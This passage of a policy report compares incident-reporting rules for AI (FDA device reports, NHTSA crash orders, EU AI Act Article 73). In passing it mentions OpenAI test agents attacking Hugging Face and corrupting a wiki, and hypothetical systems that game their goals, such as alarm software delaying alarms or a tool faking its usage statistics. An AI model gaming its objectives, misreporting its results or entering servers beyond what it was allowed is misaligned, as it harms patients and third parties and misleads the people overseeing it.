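Even if OpenAI had released its research model in Europe under the new rules, Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation for the July attack, because the rules do not let companies claim. Hugging Face could try suing for negligence, arguing that OpenAI carelessly resumed its tests after warning signs, but American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in such cases.

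The wiki comes closer to the kinds of damage the directive covers, because it is a hobby site and its pages are probably not professional data. If agents had corrupted those pages using a product released in the EU after the new rules took effect, the site's owner could seek the cost of restoring them. It would be harder to claim for the evenings the moderator spent deleting unwanted new pages, since adding pages to a wiki does not necessarily corrupt existing ones.

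## Medical device and automated vehicle reporting

Makers of medical devices and cars must report dangerous failures to a specialist regulator, whether or not an injured person sues. In the United States, the two regulators treat AI failures differently. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives reports of them under a rule that covers all medical devices, from hip implants to software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) created a special category for crashes involving automated driving.

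### The FDA's reporting rule

The FDA's rule, 21 CFR Part 803, applies to devices on the market. Software generally counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. A program sold to find strokes on brain scans is a device, but a general chatbot usually is not, even if patients ask it about their headaches. Congress has also exempted some software that advises clinicians, if they can check the basis for its advice. The rule still covers a large market. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, radiology accounts for 78% of the AI devices the FDA has cleared.

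Manufacturers have the heaviest reporting duties. The regulation lists them under *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (eCFR), and FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) explains how the agency interprets them.

| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to | FDA | 30 calendar days |
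| Manufacturer | A malfunction likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | A reportable event that needs urgent action to protect public health, or one for which the FDA has requested a faster report | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | A death that the device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
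| Hospital or similar facility | A serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | A malfunction that injured nobody | Voluntary | None |

A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The words "may have" set a low threshold for the device's role, and the possible causes include poor design, unclear labelling and user error. A reportable injury can therefore involve a device that worked exactly as designed.

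The 30 days start when any employee of the manufacturer learns of information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. The information can come from a complaint, a scientific article or a lawsuit. The manufacturer must then investigate the event and evaluate its cause. If it learns more, it must send the FDA a supplementary report. A data-breach notice, by contrast, can leave out the cause.

### How the malfunction rule captures near misses

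The WAVE Clinical Platform lets hospital staff monitor patients' heart rates and alarms remotely. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two reports of the platform failing to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither failure led to a severe outcome, but both appear in the FDA's records as malfunctions because a repeat could kill someone.

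The FDA defines a malfunction as a device's failure "to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended". The specifications include every claim in the device's labelling. FDA guidance presumes that a malfunction that has happened once will happen again, so a manufacturer can't avoid reporting one by arguing that it was a fluke. The manufacturer must report the malfunction if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and the FDA counts any chance that is "not remote" as likely. Once a particular malfunction has contributed to a death or serious injury, the manufacturer must keep reporting further cases of it. It can normally stop only after two years without another death or serious injury from that malfunction, or earlier if it has data showing that another is unlikely and the FDA agrees.

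The words "perform as intended" also fit misalignment better than most older categories do. Suppose a hospital buys AI software to reduce false alarms from bedside monitors. The software learns to delay every alarm by two minutes, because many stop by themselves in that time. Nothing has broken, and the number of false alarms falls. But the maker intended the software to pass on real alarms at once, and the delay could kill a patient, so the maker would have to report the malfunction even if a nurse noticed in time to prevent harm.

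The severity threshold still excludes a lot of strange behaviour. If the same software invented entries in its monthly usage statistics to look more effective, an alignment researcher would want to know, but the manufacturer probably wouldn't have to report it. The manufacturer also doesn't have to report an event that resulted solely from user error and injured nobody.

A more practical weakness is that hospital staff often see a near miss first, and the hospital has no duty to report it. If the nurse switches the alarm software off and tells nobody outside the ward, the manufacturer's 30-day reporting period never starts. Relying on one type of reporter also loses information. Wei and Heim cite an emergency room study in which healthcare providers identified most new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers identified others.

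### The public database

The FDA has published device reports in a database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Anyone can search these reports, unlike most reports to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. A hospital can check whether others have had trouble with a device before buying it, and researchers can study whole classes of devices.

The FDA warns in *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* that reports may be incomplete, inaccurate or biased, and that nobody can calculate how common a problem is from the reports alone. Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, describes a study in the BMJ of reports sent between September 2019 and December 2022. More than a million of them, nearly 30%, were late or had missing or invalid dates.

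The FDA is replacing MAUDE with a single platform for reports on drugs, vaccines, devices and other products it regulates. It launched the platform in March 2026 and planned to move device reports there by the end of May. The platform would publish reports in real time. The move may have been delayed, since *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), published in mid-July, still described MAUDE as a database with monthly updates. Faster publication would help researchers, but it would not change what companies have to report.

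### What reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues examined whether the system works for AI by matching 823 FDA-cleared AI devices to MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. They found 943 reports. For comparison, the BMJ study's figures imply that MAUDE received more than three million reports on devices of all kinds in a little over three years.

Two products account for most of the 943 reports. A laboratory system that identifies bacteria had 319, mostly for naming the wrong microbe, and a home blood glucose meter with a phone app had 275. The four largest product codes, the categories in which the FDA groups similar devices, add up to 776 reports, or 82%. That breakdown, from Babic and colleagues, doesn't support their statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports. Still, a few products dominate the data, and hundreds of AI devices have no reports.

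About 91% of the reports describe malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. Only two describe deaths, both of people who used the glucose meter, and there was no indication that the meter was to blame for either. Several supposed malfunctions were mistakes by users, one of whom had used expired test strips. In another case, software for analysing blood flow in the heart appeared to miss a patient's disease, but the manufacturer's investigation found that a human analyst had made the error.

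The reports also lack basic facts. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, which matters more for AI than for a scalpel because a model that works well in one hospital can do badly in another with different patients. The date of the event is missing from 32% of the reports, compared with 22% for other devices, and the reporter's occupation is missing from 30%, compared with 13%.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of devices cleared up to July 2023, found reported adverse events for 5.2% of them and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for comparable devices without AI. It is hard to tell from these figures whether AI devices are safe, because the lower rates may reflect either fewer failures or less reporting. A radiologist who ignores a useless AI tool has no reason to report it, and a wrong suggestion on a scan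 is much easier to miss than a broken pump.

### What recalls add

Recalls offer a partial check, since a company that recalls a device has acknowledged a problem with it. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices until August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months of authorisation. The researchers also searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries.

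In their data, 14 of the 43 recalled devices had a matching report in MAUDE, another seven appeared only in the European notices, and 22 appeared in neither. Some matches may have failed because product names were inconsistent, and a manufacturer that finds a fault in its own tests can recall a device before any incident occurs. Still, anyone using MAUDE to predict which AI devices companies would recall would have missed about two thirds of them.

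Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. The count excludes software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, even if those updates corrected a model's errors.

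Both studies link recalls to weak testing before sale. Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The evidence for this difference was weaker after they adjusted for other features of the devices. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. If the pattern is real, improving trials before clearance might prevent more failures than improving the reports filed afterwards.

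### Wrong outputs, drift and bias

Unlike a pump that stops, a device that makes a wrong prediction has not necessarily malfunctioned. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong. An incident report usually describes only one patient, which is not enough to detect this problem.

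Gradual loss of accuracy, or drift, is even harder to report. Suppose a hospital buys an imaging tool that marks possible lung cancers on chest X-rays. According to its label, it catches 90% of them. The hospital then starts replacing its X-ray machines, and the tool does worse on images from the new machines. Each quarter, 30 of the hospital's patients have a cancer that the tool should mark. Fifty hospitals, each with the same number of patients, are making the same change.

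| Quarter | Share of cancers caught | Missed at one hospital (of 30) | Missed at all fifty (of 1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3 | 150 |
| 2 | 87% | 4 | 200 |
| 3 | 83% | 5 | 250 |
| 4 | 80% | 6 | 300 |

By the fourth quarter the tool misses twice as many cancers as expected, an average of six per hospital instead of three. A single hospital would struggle to notice, because even if the tool still caught 90% of cancers, chance alone would produce six or more misses in about 7% of quarters. Across fifty hospitals, 300 misses instead of 150 could not plausibly be chance. But somebody would have to collect the results from all fifty and follow up the patients whose scans the tool had passed as clear, some of whom won't learn they have cancer for a year or more.

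Babic and colleagues argue that manufacturers have no means of reporting drift, because it is not an adverse event. But the FDA's definition looks wide enough to include drift, because a tool that no longer does what its label claims has malfunctioned, and missing a cancer can lead to death. In its guidance, the agency mentions trend analysis as one way a manufacturer might discover that it must file a five-day report. The bigger obstacle is that Part 803 doesn't require anyone to measure a device's accuracy after it goes on sale. A manufacturer that never compares results across hospitals may have no information that "reasonably suggests" a malfunction.

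Bias can fall outside the definition. Suppose that in the first quarter 24 of the 30 cancers are in white patients and six are in Black patients, and that the tool misses one of the 24 and two of the six. It has caught 96% of cancers in white patients and 67% in Black patients, but 90% overall, which is the rate stated on its label. Six patients are too few to prove a difference, but if the gap persisted across all fifty hospitals, it would be real and dangerous. Unless the label specified performance for each group, the manufacturer could argue that the tool met its specifications.

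Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every quarter on significant changes to a model's training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use it. Manufacturers would also test whether similar patients get similar results. Quarterly reports would work much better for drift than incident reports do, because they don't depend on someone noticing a failure. But they would cost manufacturers more, and a manufacturer might not know that a hospital had bought new X-ray machines.

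Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act already lets the FDA order manufacturers to collect and analyse data on certain devices after sale. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) recommends closer inspection of AI devices when there are objective concerns about the consistency of their output. This would spare most manufacturers the expense of monitoring, but the FDA would need another way to find out which devices' performance was drifting.

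The FDA is still working out its approach. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with questions about how to monitor them after sale. The paper had drawn more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. That month Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, announced that ECRI has a contract to help the FDA develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part and has begun receiving reports about AI through its own problem-reporting network. Schabacker doubts that having a clinician glance at an AI's reading of an X-ray protects patients much, unless the hospital audits how often clinicians catch serious errors. Such audits would also reveal near misses that currently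 go unrecorded.

### NHTSA's special category for automated driving

Carmakers had general reporting duties long before automated driving. A manufacturer must tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect, and larger manufacturers file quarterly data that include claims of deaths and injuries. These duties worked poorly for automated driving because a company could take months to decide whether its software was defective, and the quarterly data did not reliably show whether software had been driving.

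In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that required 108 named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a person supervises. NHTSA already had the power to demand information from companies when looking for defects, so it did not need a new law.

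The order applied to crashes on public roads in which the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies did not have to decide whether the software had caused the crash. They had one day to report if somebody died or needed hospital treatment, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Less serious crashes involving automated driving systems went into a monthly report. The order also covered prototypes being tested.

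NHTSA loosened the order with an amendment that took effect in June 2025. The deadline for reporting serious crashes went from one day to five. Companies no longer had to report a Level 2 crash if a tow was the only qualifying consequence, and they had to report minor crashes of automated driving systems only if the damage exceeded $1,000. The amendment reduced paperwork, particularly for Tesla, which had filed most of the Level 2 reports. It also made the data harder to compare over time, since a fall in reports after June 2025 could reflect safer software or the narrower rule.

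### What the crash reports revealed

NHTSA published the first results in June 2022, covering about ten months. Companies had reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems, 273 of them in Teslas. Six people died in the Level 2 crashes. Companies had also reported 130 crashes involving automated driving systems, 62 of them in vehicles run by Waymo. Of these 130 crashes, 108 caused no injuries.

Tesla had far more vehicles with a driver-assistance system than most rivals, and its cars sent crash data to the company automatically, so these numbers do not show that its system was the most dangerous. A carmaker without that connection might hear of a crash only if a customer complained. Even Tesla missed many crashes. When NHTSA closed its main investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data from crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device, and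 that airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-recorded crashes.

The order did not require companies to report how far their systems had driven, so nobody could calculate crash rates from the reports alone. Suppose one robotaxi company reports 60 crashes and another reports 20, but the first drove two million miles and the second drove 200,000. The second company has fewer crashes, but its crash rate is more than three times as high, at 100 per million miles compared with 30. Waymo publishes its mileage, which lets researchers calculate its crash rate, but companies with worse records have less reason to do the same. The FDA's database has the same gap because it doesn't record how often hospitals use each device.

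The reports have been more useful for finding particular faults, because engineers can use a few reports to decide what to investigate even when there are too few to establish a crash rate. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after identifying four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or dust while the company's Full Self-Driving system was in use. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

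The order did not cover near misses. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video showed one of its robotaxis driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. The robotaxi hit nothing, so Waymo had no crash to report. A rule modelled on the FDA's malfunction test would probably have covered the event, because it could kill a child if it happened again.

### Cruise's incomplete report

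On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day but left out the dragging, both then and in a follow-up report. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it, according to a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate. Staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not explain what it showed. The law firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators rather than a deliberate plan to deceive them. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false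 report to influence an investigation.

| Date | Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspension of its driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement to defer prosecution |

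The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines, which were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Within days, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. California's motor vehicle department had learned of the dragging from another agency and then asked for the full video. A single regulator that had received only Cruise's written report might have classified the incident as a crash caused by a human driver.

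NHTSA's category worked as intended, since it required Cruise to report the crash within a day, whoever was at fault. But the report left out what the software did after the first impact. That was the most important fact for preventing a repeat, and Cruise held most of the evidence. A developer reporting that its AI agent had entered someone else's server could similarly meet a deadline and leave out the worst part.

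### General and special categories under an expert regulator

The FDA's general category covers more kinds of failure, including dangerous ones that hurt nobody, but the manufacturer has to judge whether a device may have contributed to an injury or whether a wrong output was a malfunction. NHTSA's special category requires less judgement, because a company can usually establish within hours whether a car crashed and whether the software was on. That makes late or missing reports easier to prove, but the category excludes failures that don't lead to a crash.

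A special category also makes AI cases easy to find. Babic and colleagues had to match lists of AI devices to MAUDE, and even then they often could not tell whether the AI had contributed to the event. NHTSA's reports identify the type of system from the start. The FDA could get much of the same benefit without a separate rule for AI devices by adding a few questions to its existing form, such as whether AI produced the output and which version of the model was running. The EU AI Act similarly leaves most incident reporting on medical devices to the existing device rules.

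Both agencies can act on what they learn by investigating, demanding records and pushing companies into recalls. A new body that only collected reports would struggle to do this. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that such agencies may already have the powers they need but lack information about where AI causes harm. They recommend mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) likewise suggest in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that existing authorities could deal with many of the risks that a reporting system uncovers, and that reviewing their powers would show where new ones are needed.

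Neither agency's rule applied to any of the four incidents of 2026, because the agents were not medical devices and weren't driving. NHTSA's treatment of prototypes is still a useful precedent. A car under test on a public road can injure strangers, so its developer has to report a crash even if the car isn't for sale. An AI model under test that reaches the public internet can also harm strangers, but no agency with comparable expertise had a standing order requiring OpenAI or Anthropic to report such an incident.

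## Serious incidents involving high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 created an AI-specific incident category, the "serious incident". The Act sets one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and a separate one for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. An amendment in July 2026 postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, so companies are unlikely to have to report incidents involving these systems before December 2027.

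### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its purpose or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment (such as sorting CVs for employers), exam scoring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. AI that is a safety component of such a product, or is itself such a product, is high-risk if the product needs an independent safety assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

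Whether a system is high-risk depends on the Act's two lists, not on how much damage the system could do. An agent that writes software can break into other companies' servers, but it is not normally high-risk, because writing software is not on either list.

### The four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49), an AI incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly causes any of four kinds of harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission interprets each kind.

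| Harm in Article 3(49) | What the draft guidance would count |
|---|---|
| (a) Death or serious harm to health | Injuries or illnesses that need hospital treatment, impair the body, or seriously disrupt daily life |
| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Loss of a substation that would take years to replace, or of patient records that nobody can restore |
| (c) Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Significant interference with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes one ethnic group |
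| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | Property that can no longer serve its purpose, with damage above 5% of its purchase price; contaminated water or soil |

The word "irreversible" in limb (b) excludes many disruptions. If an AI system that balances a power grid blacks out a city for a day and engineers then restore the supply, the blackout probably does not meet limb (b), although a death it caused would meet limb (a). According to the draft, a provider that can't yet tell whether the damage is permanent should still send an initial report.

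Limb (c) doesn't contain the word "serious", but the Commission's draft adds a requirement of large scale so that authorities do not receive reports they have no reason to act on. One of the draft's own examples, which illustrates indirect causation, would not meet this requirement. In it, a credit scoring system wrongly flags one person as unreliable and a lender refuses the loan. DLA Piper (2025) reported that industry had broadly criticized many terms in the definition as vague or undefined.

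The draft defines a malfunction as any function of the system "not performing as intended" or falling short of the performance its provider has documented. Its examples include unexpected behaviour, downtime and loss of accuracy. A misaligned system can therefore count as malfunctioning even when every component works, much as it can under the FDA's rule for medical devices.

Unlike the FDA's rule, Article 3(49) requires actual harm. Suppose an AI system that controls a town's water treatment learns to save money by under-dosing disinfectant at night, and an engineer notices before the water leaves the plant. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, would call this a hazard rather than an incident, and the AI Act does not require the provider to report it.

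### What "directly or indirectly" means

Under the draft, an AI system causes harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without the incident or malfunction. The system can cause harm indirectly, through a person's actions. If it misreads a scan and a doctor relying on the result gives the wrong treatment, the misreading is an indirect cause of the patient's injury. The same applies when recruitment software discards qualified women's CVs and the employer interviews only the remaining candidates. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) concluded from these examples that the Commission wants the reporting duty to be broad.

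The provider therefore can't avoid reporting just because a human made the final decision. The draft does exclude harm from unexpected use or unexpected user errors. It covers only the system's intended purpose and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A provider can easily foresee a doctor trusting a wrong result that the system reports with high confidence, but perhaps not a doctor running a newborn's scan through a program meant for adults.

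### Reporting under Article 73

The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it occurred. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the EU market, and the authority is a national regulator that checks products on sale. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the report immediately after the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, suspicion of a link is enough. The article also sets maximum deadlines for reporting.

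| Event | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. The draft would require a report only if the breach is also a serious incident.

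The maximum reporting periods start when a provider becomes aware of a serious incident, so it should not be able to delay a report by prolonging its investigation. But causation is part of the definition of a serious incident, so a provider could argue that it was not aware of one until it knew its system was involved. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, which gives providers less reason to wait.

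Deployers, such as employers using CV sorters, often see the harm first. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples of such alterations include software updates, overwritten training data and edited log files. A provider can still fix a dangerous fault overnight if it tells the authority first. The requirement protects the evidence that investigators of misaligned behaviour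 would most need.

The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall or a ban on sales. This is rarely enough time to establish why an AI system behaved as it did, so early measures will often be based on the harm alone. The authority must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. According to Latham & Watkins, a company that breaks the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

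### The guidance is still a draft

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Lawyers expected a final version in time for August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

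The draft is unfinished. A sentence on when providers should involve the independent bodies that certify products breaks off before giving any conditions, and an example about medical devices is left blank. Even a final version would not bind the courts, although authorities would probably follow it.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026. It delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the high-risk rules. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

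Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives. However, it appears to bind few companies, if any, because Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems already on sale before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The deployer's duty to warn the provider is in Article 26, which is part of Section 3 and therefore also postponed.

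Under Article 111(2), a company that first sells a CV sorter in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design can keep selling copies without ever coming under Article 73. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2030. Developers update most AI products often, so the number of systems that stay exempt will depend heavily on how large an update must be to count as a significant change.

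### Reports to the AI Office

The amendment also changed who receives some of the reports. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now has exclusive supervision of two groups of AI systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose model, where the same company or corporate group developed both;
- systems that are, or are built into, the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

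Providers of high-risk systems in these groups will report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool based on its own model, it would report to the AI Office, while a small German company that built the same tool on OpenAI's model would report to a national authority. If both tools discriminated because of the same flaw in the model, each regulator would see only part of the problem.

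National authorities remain responsible for the exceptions to the first group, which include AI in products covered by Annex I, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, as well as systems provided by police, border authorities and certain financial institutions.

The AI Office must pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. For many American companies that would be Ireland, even if the people harmed were in Poland. The advantage of reporting to the AI Office is that it also supervises the underlying models. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system, order a company to keep its records and impose fines for breaking any applicable provision of the Act.

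### When older rules take priority

Article 73(9) and (10) limit what companies must report under the AI Act when an older reporting duty already covers an AI failure. Paragraph 9 applies to providers of Annex III systems who are subject to equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. Paragraph 10 applies to AI medical devices. In both cases, the company reports deaths, injuries and damage under the older rules, and uses the AI Act only to report infringements of fundamental rights.

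The European Commission draft treats the reporting rules in several other laws as equivalent to those in the AI Act. These include NIS2, the law on cyber incidents, as well as a similar law on disruptions to essential services and one on computer failures at banks and insurers. The draft gives examples of incidents that would still be reported under the AI Act. In one example, software that decides where to cut electricity during a shortage uses a stand-in for household income, so poor districts lose power more often. The network's operator might have no disruption to report under NIS2, because the software balanced supply and demand as intended. In another example, an insurance tool guesses people's genetic risks from their pharmacy purchases and raises their premiums.

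This division makes sense where the older rule works well. Medical device regulators know much more about injuries than a new AI authority would, and companies avoid filing the same report twice. A new category is useful for discrimination by products, which few older rules required anyone to report. Recruitment software has no sector regulator to take its reports, so Article 73 applies to it in full.

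The arrangement works less well for critical infrastructure. Article 73(9) refers to *providers* with equivalent duties, but NIS2 applies mainly to the operator of an electricity network, so a software company that sells the network a control system may have no duties under it. The draft ignores this distinction and says that, for all infrastructure systems on the list, only rights infringements remain reportable under the AI Act. If the final guidance keeps that reading, limb (b) and its two-day deadline will hardly ever apply to the systems they seem written for. The operator would report the disruption, but the software company, which is best placed to explain the software's behaviour, might not have to.

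Cars and aircraft stay under their own safety laws, outside Article 73. Makers of AI toys and lifts may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and their sector's rules. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to add rules reflecting Article 73 to the machinery law by August 2028. Makers of factory robots would then have an AI-specific duty within a law they already follow.

### One diagnostic system, two reports

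Suppose a company launches software in 2029 that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Clinics in the Netherlands use it on thousands of patients. It misses the disease in 100 of the 2,000 white patients who have it, or 5%, and in 60 of the 300 Black patients who have it, or 20%. Two of the patients it missed lose sight in one eye because treatment starts too late.

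| | The lost sight | The unequal results |
|---|---|---|
| Law | EU Medical Device Regulation | AI Act, Article 73(10) |
| Trigger | The failure led, or might have led, to serious harm to health | An infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights |
| Recipient | The authority for medical devices | The authority the Netherlands has chosen for reports on rights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 if the harm was unanticipated | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |

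The Medical Device Regulation covers failures that "might have led" to serious harm, so the manufacturer may have to report a missed case even if a second doctor caught it in time. Leaving injuries to the older law therefore gives regulators reports of near misses that Article 3(49) would exclude. The regulation also requires manufacturers to report significant increases in less serious incidents, which could reveal a gradual loss of accuracy.

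The rights report is harder to trigger because each missed case looks like an ordinary error until somebody compares error rates across groups, and clinics might not record patients' ethnicity. The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data, and only when detecting bias strictly required it and no other data would do. The 2026 amendment helps a little by extending that permission to deployers, such as the clinics. If the manufacturer makes the comparison a year after the first patient loses sight, the rights report will arrive a year after the first report. The medical regulator could spend that year investigating individual errors without knowing that they followed a pattern.

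The manufacturer must also decide whether the pattern is an infringement. EU law prohibits racial discrimination in healthcare, including apparently neutral practices that put one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. But the manufacturer could argue that any infringement is the clinics', because they provide the care, or that 60 missed cases are not "large scale". A company that files the report comes close to admitting that its product helped someone break the law. OSHA tells American employers that reporting an injury does not imply fault, but Article 73 contains no such statement. A trigger based on a measured difference in error rates would be easier to apply than one that depends on a legal conclusion.

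### Several systems, several causes

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidance for assuming that each incident comes from a single system and a single event. Two of the three work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies how AI systems interact. They cite pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which reacted to one another until prices rose, without any agreement between the sellers. Their other example is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems triggered one another and erased nearly a trillion dollars in share value within minutes. They want the guidance to recognise harm that emerges from interactions or builds up over many small events. The Commission does not seem to have replied publicly.

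Part of the criticism goes too far. Article 3(49) does not limit an incident to one cause, and two systems can meet the draft's causation test at once. More fundamentally, neither the petrol nor the trading example involves a use on the high-risk lists, so better guidance could not make those incidents reportable. Only legislators, or the Commission using its powers to amend the lists, could bring such systems within Article 73.

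The criticism is stronger for high-risk systems. Suppose an ambulance service buys two AI systems from different companies. One grades emergency calls and becomes stricter when few ambulances are free. The other sends crews home when few calls are graded urgent. On a quiet evening, fewer urgent calls lead to fewer crews, which leads to stricter grading and so to even fewer urgent calls. A man with chest pains gets a low grade, waits two hours and dies.

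The man might have lived if either system had not been used, so each could count as a cause. But both systems performed as documented, and the draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. Each company could check its own logs, find no deviation and conclude that it had nothing to report. Fernández Ashman and colleagues propose that the final guidance say that unexpected behaviour can arise from the interaction of systems. This would remove that excuse, but each company would still have only half of the evidence unless the ambulance service or the authority combined the two sets of logs.

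The critics also object that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no way to submit reports. The Act lets people complain to an authority about suspected infringements, but they have to allege that someone broke the Act, and an outsider may know only that something strange has happened. The researchers who found the agents' posts on the German wiki were in that position.

The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 interacting agents, all belonging to OpenAI, so it would have been clear which company should report. But Article 73 would not have applied to the attack even if every postponed rule had been in force, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had not put them on the EU market for a high-risk use. Nothing known about the wiki, Medicare or visa agents suggests that they were high-risk systems either.

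## Serious incidents involving the most capable models under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's second reporting duty depends on how capable a model is, regardless of its use, so it can cover a hacking agent that Article 73 does not cover. When Wei and Heim compared countries in July 2025, only the EU and China required incident reports about general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks.

### Which models carry systemic risk

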